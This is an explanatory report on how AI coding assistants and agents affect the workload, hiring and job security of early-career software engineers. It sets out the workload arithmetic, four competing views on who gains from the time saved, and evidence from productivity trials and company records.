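# Do AI tools change the economics of work for early-career engineers? Evidence on workload, deadlines and job security

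## Background: what AI does in a software team, and what a time saving can turn into

Software engineers write, test and maintain the programs that companies sell or rely on. Since about 2023, many have used AI tools that generate code from plain-language descriptions, and by 2026 those tools wrote most of the new code at some firms. Early-career engineers, or juniors, are in roughly their first few years of this work. Researchers with payroll records usually identify them by age, 22 to 25, while researchers who study hiring use job level. Juniors have traditionally done a large share of the short, well-specified programming that the tools do best.

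If a task that used to take a junior a day now takes half a day, either the junior or the employer can benefit from the time saved. The junior may go home earlier. The employer may ask for more work in the same week, or for the same work from fewer people. A firm that needs fewer people can stop recruiting, in which case the loss falls on graduates who would otherwise have got their first job there.

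### From a ticket to a release

Junior engineers do fairly similar work across firms, though the mix of tasks differs. A team lead keeps a queue of tickets, which are short written requests for a repair or an addition, and gives the junior the smaller ones, such as fixing a date that displays wrongly, adding a field to a form, or letting customers download a report as a spreadsheet. The junior reads enough of the existing program to find the right place, writes the change, and writes tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still does what it should. Juniors also spend some of the week answering senior colleagues' comments on their earlier changes, some reading other people's changes, and a good deal learning how the system works. Senior engineers do all of this too, but they spend more time deciding what to build and how the parts should fit together. *AI-Assisted Programming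 and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of 5,414 large firms, found that 72% of junior technical hires went into code-intensive roles before AI coding tools reached those firms.

To get a change to customers, an engineer first puts it in a pull request, a packet of code changes that others must check before it joins the product. Colleagues read it and comment (code review), automated tests check whether it breaks anything, scanners look for security holes, and someone approves the release. Large companies also restrict who may alter live systems and log every change, as Raymond and Dillon describe. Much of this happens on one platform, GitHub Enterprise, so researchers can count it.

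*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized software company, where 802 developers produced 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 7,000 a month. The paper divides the life of a pull request into coding, pickup (the wait until a reviewer starts) and review. A tool that speeds up coding does not shorten pickup or review, and may lengthen them if pull requests arrive faster than people can read them. At this company, the load per reviewer doubled. Review catches defects and also lets engineers pass on knowledge of the program, so a junior has more at stake in it than the speed of release.

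### Assistants and agents

An AI coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes it. GitHub Copilot, the assistant in Raymond and Dillon's study, went on sale to large firms in January 2023 and had two main features up to mid-2025. One uses the code around the cursor to suggest the next line, a whole function or a test. The other is a chat window where the engineer can ask what a piece of the program does or why it fails, which a junior might otherwise have asked a colleague. The engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

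An AI coding agent carries out a whole programming task by itself. The engineer describes the result she wants, and the agent searches the program, edits the files, runs the tests, corrects its own errors and submits a pull request for her to check. Anthropic's Claude Code is an example, and its version for large firms dates from August 2025. Engineers who use an agent spend less time typing and more time describing and checking, and this shift can happen quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90% over the 28 months of data, most steeply after Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. The firm set no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI tools, and He and colleagues read its results as an upper bound on what other firms should expect.

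METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how much an agent can do unaided using what it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do rather than how long the agent works, since an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the human did.

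Time horizons have lengthened quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The trend is more certain than any single estimate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran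 from 5.3 to 66 hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day and a half of an engineer's job, because the tasks used to measure the horizon are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, so the comparison is closer to a junior in the first weeks than to a colleague who has looked after the system for years. Agents also succeed unevenly. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon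 of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on roughly a third of them and failed every time on another third. Results were similarly uneven inside OpenAI, where agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models), according to company figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). An engineer who hands over a ticket does not know beforehand whether the agent will succeed, so someone still has to check the work.

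### The arithmetic of a time saving

For any team in any week, the following holds by definition:

**hours per worker = (hours per unit of output × output) ÷ number of workers**

In an invented example, ten engineers deliver 100 features a week. Each feature takes 4 hours of human work, so the team needs 400 hours a week, or 40 per engineer. AI then cuts the human work to 3 hours per feature.

| What happens to the saving | Hours per feature | Features a week | Engineers | Hours per engineer |
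|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Same output, same team | 3 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Same team, old working week | 3 | 133 | 10 | 40 |
| Same output, old working week | 3 | 100 | 7.5 | 40 |
| Management asks for 150 features | 3 | 150 | 10 | 45 |

In the last row, the tool saves the promised quarter of the hours per feature, but everyone works five hours more a week. This is because output rises by half, to 150 features, and a saving of a quarter allows a rise of only a third at unchanged hours. In general, if a tool saves a share *s* of the hours per unit, the same team can raise output by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) without working longer. To double output with the same people and hours, an employer therefore needs a tool that halves the human work per unit, including checking.

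*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot experiment, measured a saving of nearly that size. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and asked them to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a saving of 45%. Both groups had AI, so this is the saving from using the newer model instead of the older one. The rules gave everyone eight hours, so a participant with Fable 5 could spend the remaining 3.6 making the script even faster, which fits the third row of the table rather than the second.

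In this identity, hours per unit must include all the time people spend on writing, review and repair. Suppose the original 4 hours were 3 of writing and 1 of review, and AI halves the writing time but doubles the review time because the reviewer now faces code that no colleague wrote. The feature then takes 3.5 hours, whereas counting only the change in writing time would give 2.5. The average also doesn't show whose time changed, and the hours saved may be a junior's while the hours added are a senior's.

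The table does not show effort. In the third row, each engineer still works 40 hours but finishes about 13 features instead of 10, and has to keep more problems in mind. Researchers use the term work intensification when people put in more effort per hour, juggle more tasks at once or take fewer pauses. This can happen without overtime, so a study that measures only working hours will miss it.

Which row a team ends up in depends first on demand. A firm with a long list of features that customers would pay for has good reason to use the saved hours to produce more, while a firm whose customers want nothing more gains only by cutting hours or people. The outcome also depends on bargaining power. Engineers whom rival firms are trying to hire can keep some of the saved time or take it as pay, but a junior has much less to bargain with when few firms are hiring. Managers still have some choice,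 because they decide how many posts to fill and set output targets, which state how much work they expect from each engineer, such as a number of pull requests per month.

Raymond and Dillon describe the same mechanism as three channels from AI to a firm's demand for labour. The first, higher productivity on existing tasks, lowers the hours per unit. The second, a larger scale of production, raises output. The third is the reallocation of tasks between roles and levels of seniority, which the identity omits because it treats all engineers as interchangeable. The arithmetic is the same whether a team that shrinks from 10 engineers to 7.5 loses its juniors or its most expensive seniors.

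### Terms in the employment studies

Economists often begin from AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. The score doesn't depend on use, so a programmer whose employer forbids the tools is as exposed as one who uses them all day. AI adoption means actual use, and studies set different thresholds for it. Raymond and Dillon count a firm as an adopter from the month it first holds a Copilot licence. He and colleagues count a developer as using AI in any month with a logged accepted line of AI code or any logged spending on Claude Code.

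AI is a substitute for a worker when it reduces the need for that worker, and a complement when it makes the worker more valuable. The same AI agent can be both on one team if it takes over a junior engineer's tickets and gives a senior engineer time to do twice as much design work.

A firm's headcount grows with hiring and falls with separations, which include both resignations and dismissals. Because some people leave every year anyway, an employer can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer replacements. Raymond and Dillon found that firms did less technical hiring after adopting Copilot, with no change in separations.

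Several of the studies use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from everything else happening to technology firms. This method compares the change in a group affected by something with the change in a group not yet affected. If firms with AI go from 50 hires a month to 40 while firms still without it go from 50 to 46 (invented numbers again), the general slump explains 4 of the lost hires and the other 6 are the estimated effect of AI. The estimate is valid only if hiring in both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, so a poorly matched comparison group can create a false effect or hide a real one.

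Most of the hiring data also describe older tools. Raymond and Dillon's employment records stop in June 2025, and until then large firms mainly used assistants that completed lines of code and answered questions. He et al. follow agents up to April 2026, but only in one company, and they measure pull requests rather than recruitment. Estimates from the assistant period may understate the effect on hiring of agents that take a ticket and return a finished pull request. They could also overstate it if firms held back on recruitment while they worked out what to build with the new tools. Raymond and Dillon describe their results as an initial adjustment, after which hiring could move in either direction.

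## Four views of what AI does to early-career engineers

Most people who write about AI and junior engineers accept that the tools speed up at least some routine programming, but they disagree about who gains from it. In 2025 and 2026, engineers, economists and employers mostly argued for four positions, each based on a few premises that can be challenged separately. Many people combine these positions, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued for two of them within about a month.

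### The beginner-gains view

1. A new engineer at first costs a firm more than she contributes, because she works slowly and takes up senior colleagues' time.
2. AI removes drudgery and answers the questions that hold a beginner up, so beginners gain more from it than experts do.
3. Juniors therefore start to pay their way sooner.
4. So juniors gain time for learning and for harder work, and firms have more reason to hire them.

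Kent Beck, a programmer and consultant, makes the fullest case in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*. He treats hiring a junior as a bet. The firm invests salary and senior engineers' attention now for productivity later, and it loses the bet if the junior leaves too soon. Suppose 20% of juniors leave each year. If a junior needs 24 months to become worth more than she costs, 36% leave before that point (1 − 0.8²). If AI shortens the period to nine months, about 15% do (1 − 0.8^0.75). Beck's numbers are illustrative, but a shorter period means fewer lost bets at any rate of turnover.

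Beck thinks AI shortens a junior's ramp-up by narrowing the search. A junior who used to spend three hours working out which programming interface to use can spend twenty minutes comparing the options that the AI lists. She then uses the spare time to ask how else she could have done the task, or which tests are missing. The shorter ramp-up depends on her using the time this way, so Beck says firms must manage juniors "for learning, not production", which he doesn't expect to happen by itself. If a manager fills the spare time with more tickets, the junior will finish more tickets but her ramp-up may not get shorter. One reader replied to Beck that some teams use juniors to spare seniors from toil, and that those teams will need fewer people once AI does the toil.

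Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, came to a similar view after a retreat on the future of software engineering. Its findings, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, describe juniors as "more profitable than they have ever been" and as better with AI tools than seniors, who have habits to unlearn. Thoughtworks was more concerned about mid-level engineers who started during the long hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals.

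Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), met executives who thought they could replace all their junior staff with AI. Willison quotes him as calling the idea "the dumbest thing I've ever heard". According to the blogger nimeshjm, Garman was concerned about who would learn the systems in ten years' time. That is a good reason for the industry as a whole to train juniors, but a weaker one for any single firm, which can hope to hire engineers whom other firms have trained.

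Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, answers that poaching costs more than training and that outsiders take longer to adapt to a company's systems. In February 2026 she said that IBM was tripling its entry-level hiring, including for software developers (Fore, 2026, *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*). IBM also redesigned the jobs so that junior developers will spend less time on routine code and more with customers. According to IBM's own account, they will also check AI output for quality and bias. Dropbox planned to expand its internship and graduate programmes by 25%. Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the IT services firm Cognizant, said in 2025 that the company was hiring more graduates than ever and that he expected the staff pyramid to become "broader and shorter".

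Hiring plans are stronger evidence than opinions because they cost money, but a plan to triple hiring is hard to judge without the starting number. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had already promised more graduate hiring in October 2025. A week later, the company announced thousands of job cuts, though it expected new hires to keep its US headcount roughly flat.

In *What about juniors?*, Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, wants new engineers to own projects and deadlines and talk to customers much earlier than they used to. He thinks those who are comfortable with this wider job shouldn't worry about their careers, while those who want to take tasks off a backlog have "a less clear path". Taking tasks off a backlog is much of what firms have hired juniors to do.

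### The intensification view

1. AI makes tasks easier to start and brings unfamiliar ones within reach, so people take on work that they would have postponed or left to others.
2. Colleagues and managers see the extra output and come to expect it.
3. An employee on a fixed salary has no claim on the extra output and cannot safely do less than her colleagues.
4. So the saved time turns into more work at a faster pace. The gain goes to the employer, or to customers where competition forces prices down.

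Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, argue for the first two premises from eight months of observation at a technology company. Their *Harvard Business Review* article, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describes a loop in which AI speeds up some tasks, people come to expect speed, and they then rely on AI more and attempt more. Managers don't have to order any of this. Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that "expectations can gradually reset" until extra effort becomes standard performance.

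The programmer Steve Yegge argues for the third premise with a thought experiment in his essay "The AI Vampire", which Willison (2026) quotes. An engineer is the only person at her company who uses AI, and it makes her ten times as productive. If she works eight hours a day, she ends up exhausted and her employer gets the whole gain, since nobody will raise her salary ninefold. If she works one hour a day and matches her colleagues' output, she gets the whole gain herself. Yegge advises working three or four hours. But she can keep up on a short day only until her colleagues get the same tools and become as fast as she is. A junior engineer, who still has to build a reputation, is badly placed to work short days even before then.

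Expectations have risen. Executives surveyed by the consultancy Bain in 2024 projected productivity gains of 20% to 30% in software development, and many now expect fivefold to tenfold gains over the next several years. Bain finds that most companies still see only single-digit percentage improvements in efficiency. To deliver five times as much in the same hours, a team needs AI to remove 80% of the human work per feature. If management sets a fivefold target and AI removes only half the work, the same people would need to work two and a half times their old hours. Nobody can do that for long, so either the target or the quality of the work has to drop.

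### The substitution view

1. Some knowledge is codified, meaning that people can write it down and teach it. Other knowledge is tacit, and people acquire it by practice.
2. AI is good at applying knowledge that exists as text and much weaker at what people learn from experience.
3. Juniors bring mostly codified knowledge, and firms hire them for well-specified tasks. Experienced engineers supply judgment.
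4. An experienced engineer who directs AI agents can get those tasks done without a junior, and her judgment now shapes far more output.
5. So firms hire fewer juniors and put a higher value on experience.

Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), offer an explanation for the pattern in their payroll study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that centers on the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. They say this explanation is consistent with their data but do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says his company is hiring more people with long experience because of the fourth premise. "The returns on intuition are much greater than before", he said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. A senior researcher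 used to need a large team to run experiments, and now Claude runs them.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Anthropic's study of its own staff, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) write that the company sought a smaller share of juniors for technical posts as agents spread through it. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. According to a passage quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14%. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

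These percentages come from a company that tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff also tripled, say from 100 to 300, the number of juniors doubled from 21 (21%) to 42 (14%). Anthropic therefore grew mainly by adding experienced people, but it still had a use for juniors. It also sells the agents in question. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing as the company was preparing to list its shares, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

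Other employers have similar intentions. Fore cites a report by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which 37% of organisations planned to replace early-career roles with AI.

Amodei's forecasts are the best known, and they cover entry-level office work in general, not just software. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, traces how they changed. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done. By June he had returned to his earlier pessimism, arguing that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to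 the technology. In a November report, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, Puri (2026) gives a less specific version of the warning, that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Clark expects economic growth far above trend together with a rise in unemployment normally seen only in a recession.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the staff study, disagrees with both of them about the scale of the effect. He wrote in July 2026 that AI had so far made no significant difference to the US labour market, and he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But he noted weaker hiring of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. There are so few junior engineers that firms could stop hiring them altogether without changing the national unemployment rate much.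 McCrory's figures are therefore evidence against Amodei's forecast for the whole economy, but they do not settle the narrower claim about juniors.

### The other-causes view

1. Firms cut junior hiring mainly for reasons other than AI's ability to do the work.
2. AI makes software cheaper to build.
3. Demand for software is elastic, so customers respond to lower prices by buying much more of it.
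4. People still have to decide what to build and check the result, so more software means more work for engineers.
5. So demand for engineers will rise, and juniors' prospects will recover with it.

The claim about past causes and the claim about future demand are independent, and many writers make only one of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss interest rates, remote work and lingering distortions from the pandemic as past causes, but doubt that these account for the whole pattern. High interest rates could hurt juniors in particular, because expensive borrowing makes firms value distant returns less and, as in Beck's model, a junior is an investment that pays off late. Firms would therefore have had reason to cut their graduate intake when rates rose, even without AI. Trindade (2026), in *The Kids Are Alright*, adds slower growth in the technology industry and an old prejudice against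 juniors. He once joined a company that hired only senior engineers because it believed juniors would break its complicated system, and he regards the AI argument against juniors as the same mistake.

Three other explanations involve AI but don't assume that it can do a junior's job. Murphy (2026), in *AI didn't kill your junior pipeline. You did*, blames executives who came back from conferences convinced that AI now does junior work and never checked. The web developer who blogs as seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, thinks AI has changed the job so much that firms can no longer tell which beginners will be good at it, because the old coding interview tests the wrong skill. The third explanation is that applicants now use AI to apply for far more jobs. Chain of Thought's *Is AI taking software engineering jobs?* (2026), a write-up of an interview with Daniel Chait, who runs the recruitment software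 company Greenhouse, reports that applications are up 239% since ChatGPT appeared and 75% fewer reach a hire. If the second figure is a fall in the share of applications that succeed, hires fell by only about 15% (3.39 × 0.25 ≈ 0.85), and applicants would be struggling mostly because there are more applications for each job, not because there are fewer jobs.

The argument about future demand depends on how customers respond to a lower price. When AI cut the work per feature by a quarter for the invented team of ten, total hours stayed the same only if output rose by a third, from 100 features a week to 133. Suppose the firm also lowers its price by a quarter. If customers then want 120 features a week, there is work for nine engineers, and if they want 150, there is enough for eleven.

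Economists call demand elastic when a lower price raises total spending on a product. If the price of a feature is proportional to the hours it takes, *c*, and a 1% price cut always raises sales by about *ε* percent, total hours are proportional to *c*^(1 − *ε*). As features get cheaper, total hours then rise if *ε* is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. People often call the rise in hours the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

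Some anecdotal evidence supports elastic demand. Engineers have automated their own work for decades, and, as apenwarr (2026) writes in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, "somehow we keep finding more engineering to do". nimeshjm quotes Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, as saying that the smartest companies would hire more developers. In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, Collie (2026) contrasts his small data consultancy with Meta, which was cutting 8,000 employees and cancelling 6,000 vacancies. One new job does little to offset the loss of those 14,000 positions, but a great many small firms have never employed a developer, and new demand would appear there first.

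However, the growth in output needed to keep the same engineers busy rises steeply as AI saves more work. If AI removes 90% of the human work per feature, as in Amodei's hopeful remark of May 2026, output has to grow tenfold. Bain similarly says that firms' business teams must find uses for software as fast as the engineers can deliver it. Lichtenberg points out that the Jevons effect also needs time for markets and workers to adjust, while Amodei says that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind. Engineers who graduated in 2025 would get little help from a recovery that took ten years.

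### Which views can be true together

The intensification and substitution views are compatible. Ranganathan and Ye observed that workers with AI absorbed tasks "that might previously have justified additional help or headcount". At such a firm, existing staff work harder, so the firm never advertises the junior post. Causation can also run the other way, when a team doesn't replace juniors who leave and the remaining staff take on their work.

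AI can help a junior with every task and still harm her career. It may halve the time she needs for a ticket, but if it lets a senior colleague finish the same ticket in ten minutes, her improvement doesn't get her hired. Once she has a job, she may also learn less from colleagues if she gets quick answers from AI. Engineers at Anthropic told the company's researchers that they now ask Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues, and one regretted that junior people came to them less often. Beck's juniors would have to make up for this with deliberate study, but on the intensification view, other work would fill the time they need for it.

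Elastic demand and substitution can both occur if the new work goes to experienced people. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (October 2026) reported a 15% rise in US software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, alongside a 20% fall in young developers' employment. Those who expect demand to protect juniors must therefore also assume that firms will want beginners as well as more engineers in total. LaMoreaux and Kumar support this assumption by saying that AI makes beginners more useful, which is the beginner-gains view.

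Where the views do conflict, the disagreement comes down to seven questions:

- Does AI make engineers faster once checking and repair count, and do beginners gain most? The beginner-gains view depends on both, while Clark's "returns on intuition" imply that experts gain more.
- Do the saved hours become free time, or does other work fill them?
- Do employers respond with shorter deadlines and higher output targets, or does the pressure come mostly from workers themselves, as at the company that Ranganathan and Ye observed?
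- Has hiring of young engineers fallen in numbers, or only as a share of a growing total?
- How much of any fall is due to AI, and is that because AI does the work or because managers believe it will?
- Are juniors who already have jobs less secure, or do firms adjust almost entirely by not hiring?
- If AI does the beginner's tasks, can juniors still acquire the tacit knowledge that makes a senior engineer valuable? Beck thinks they can learn faster than before, provided that someone gives them the time.

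## Does AI make engineers faster, and do beginners gain most?

The claim that beginners gain most from AI coding tools still comes largely from trials in 2022 and 2023, which provide its best experimental support. The tools at that time suggested the next few lines of code. Engineers now hand whole tickets to agents, so the trials' estimates of time saved are out of date. Whether beginners also gain most from agents depends on why they gained most from code completion.

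### Trials of code completion

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 95 freelance programmers, 45 of them randomly assigned to use GitHub Copilot. It ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. Everyone had to write a small web server that passed twelve automated tests, and faster finishers earned more. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Less experienced programmers saved more time, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Participants averaged six years of experience, so the less experienced ones were not necessarily beginners. The task also suited the tool, since nobody had to fit the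 server into a large existing product or get it past a reviewer. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which make and sell Copilot.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three experiments that companies ran on their own staff during ordinary work:

- Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers from September 2022, choosing some individually and others by team.
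- Accenture offered it to a random 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July 2023.
- An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to all 3,054 of its developers in autumn 2023, but in random order, so that some teams had it six weeks before others.

Many developers ignored the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore scale up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on people who took up the tool because of the offer. For example, if 40% of a group accept and the group's output rises by 10%, the effect on those who accepted is 25%. Across the three experiments combined, Copilot raised the number of pull requests its users completed per week by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result was statistically significant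 on its own. The researchers excluded another Accenture experiment because a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

Only Microsoft's data could be split by experience. Recent hires and junior staff there adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it, a result that Cui and colleagues call suggestive. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers found a time saving of about 21% on a complex task.

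The best-known evidence on novices comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 support staff who were given an AI assistant that recommended replies. Their employer introduced it in stages rather than at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the trials with programmers. Productivity rose by 14% on average. Newer and less skilled staff gained most, while the most skilled and experienced gained little. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that less skilled staff began to write more like highly skilled ones when they used the assistant, so it seems to have passed on good practice that the best staff already had. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI can disrupt the workflows of top performers.

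Code completion plausibly helps beginners for the same reason. A suggestion that contains the right function saves a junior engineer from searching the documentation, but an engineer who already knows the function saves only some typing.

### METR's slowdown and the follow-up

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR studied 16 developers who had long worked on established open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

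The trial used AI tools from February to June 2025, and the developers in it knew their projects well, so they had little need for a tool that fills gaps in knowledge. It included no beginners, so it couldn't compare their gains with those of experts. METR's own attempt to repeat the trial suggests that its results are also out of date for experienced developers.

METR (2026) reported in February that the new experiment had problems. It had started in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. By then many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If the tasks on which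 AI helps most are left out, the experiment underestimates the average time saved, and losing the most enthusiastic developers probably has the same effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers worked on other tasks while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task took. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

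In the raw figures, the original developers were 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR's earlier estimate for the original group was 19% slower, so *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, is wrong to describe that group's estimate as essentially unchanged, although the new interval still includes zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but it regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much.

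*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), tries to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that these resembled the best cases in the data, TFD estimated an overall speedup of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, so this figure is a rough guide to the size of the bias and should not replace METR's estimate.

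METR's later pilot compared two Anthropic models on a fixed task. It gave everyone AI, which avoided refusals but means the pilot can't show how much time AI saves over working by hand.

### Why felt speed is a poor guide

The developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI helped them, but the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' experiment underestimated it. The freelancers estimated an average gain of 35%, when Copilot had cut completion time by more than half. A manager therefore can't correct a staff survey by subtracting a fixed amount from the answers.

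One likely source of error is that AI moves effort from writing to checking. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* describes an analysis of 1,110 comments that Google engineers wrote in late 2025 about how AI had changed their work. Engineers found it easier to start a task and quicker to produce a first version, but they often spent the saved time checking the code or rewording their instructions. They could produce a prototype almost at once, but handling unusual cases and connecting it to internal systems could take more effort than building the whole thing by hand.

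When Afroz and colleagues surveyed 415 developers, frequent AI users reported slightly better results than others on most measures of productivity, but both groups' typical answers were close to "no change". One respondent said AI got a job 70% done in minutes, but the remaining 30% took nearly as long as the whole job used to. More than four fifths of the respondents had over five years' experience, so the survey provides little evidence about juniors.

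### What company and GitHub records add

Researchers who use work records don't need anyone to give up AI, but they have to rule out other reasons why heavy users produce more. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) tracked 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. It compared each engineer only with herself in other weeks and controlled for the time she spent in programming tools and web browsers. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of heaviest use.

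Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations. If a team's deadline drove both AI use and output, an engineer's Copilot use should also predict her teammates' output, but the association was only 1% to 2%. Engineers also weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files. But the data can't rule out that engineers use Copilot most in weeks when their work is easy or suits the tool, so some of the 40% may reflect these differences between weeks. The paper doesn't break down results by experience.

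Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied agents from January to April 2026, also at Microsoft. They looked at engineers who were using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in early January, and used data on colleagues who never used either to predict how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents. The agent users merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded after four months. Microsoft engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from that older tool. As with the Copilot study, all the authors work for Microsoft.

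Public code shows both much larger and much smaller effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. They counted commits, the small batches of changes that developers save as they work. Code completion raised commits by about 40%, and completion and agents together by about 180%. People often adopt a new tool as they begin a busy period, which would inflate these figures. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting rise of 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, which is a good reason not to apply estimates from older models to current ones.

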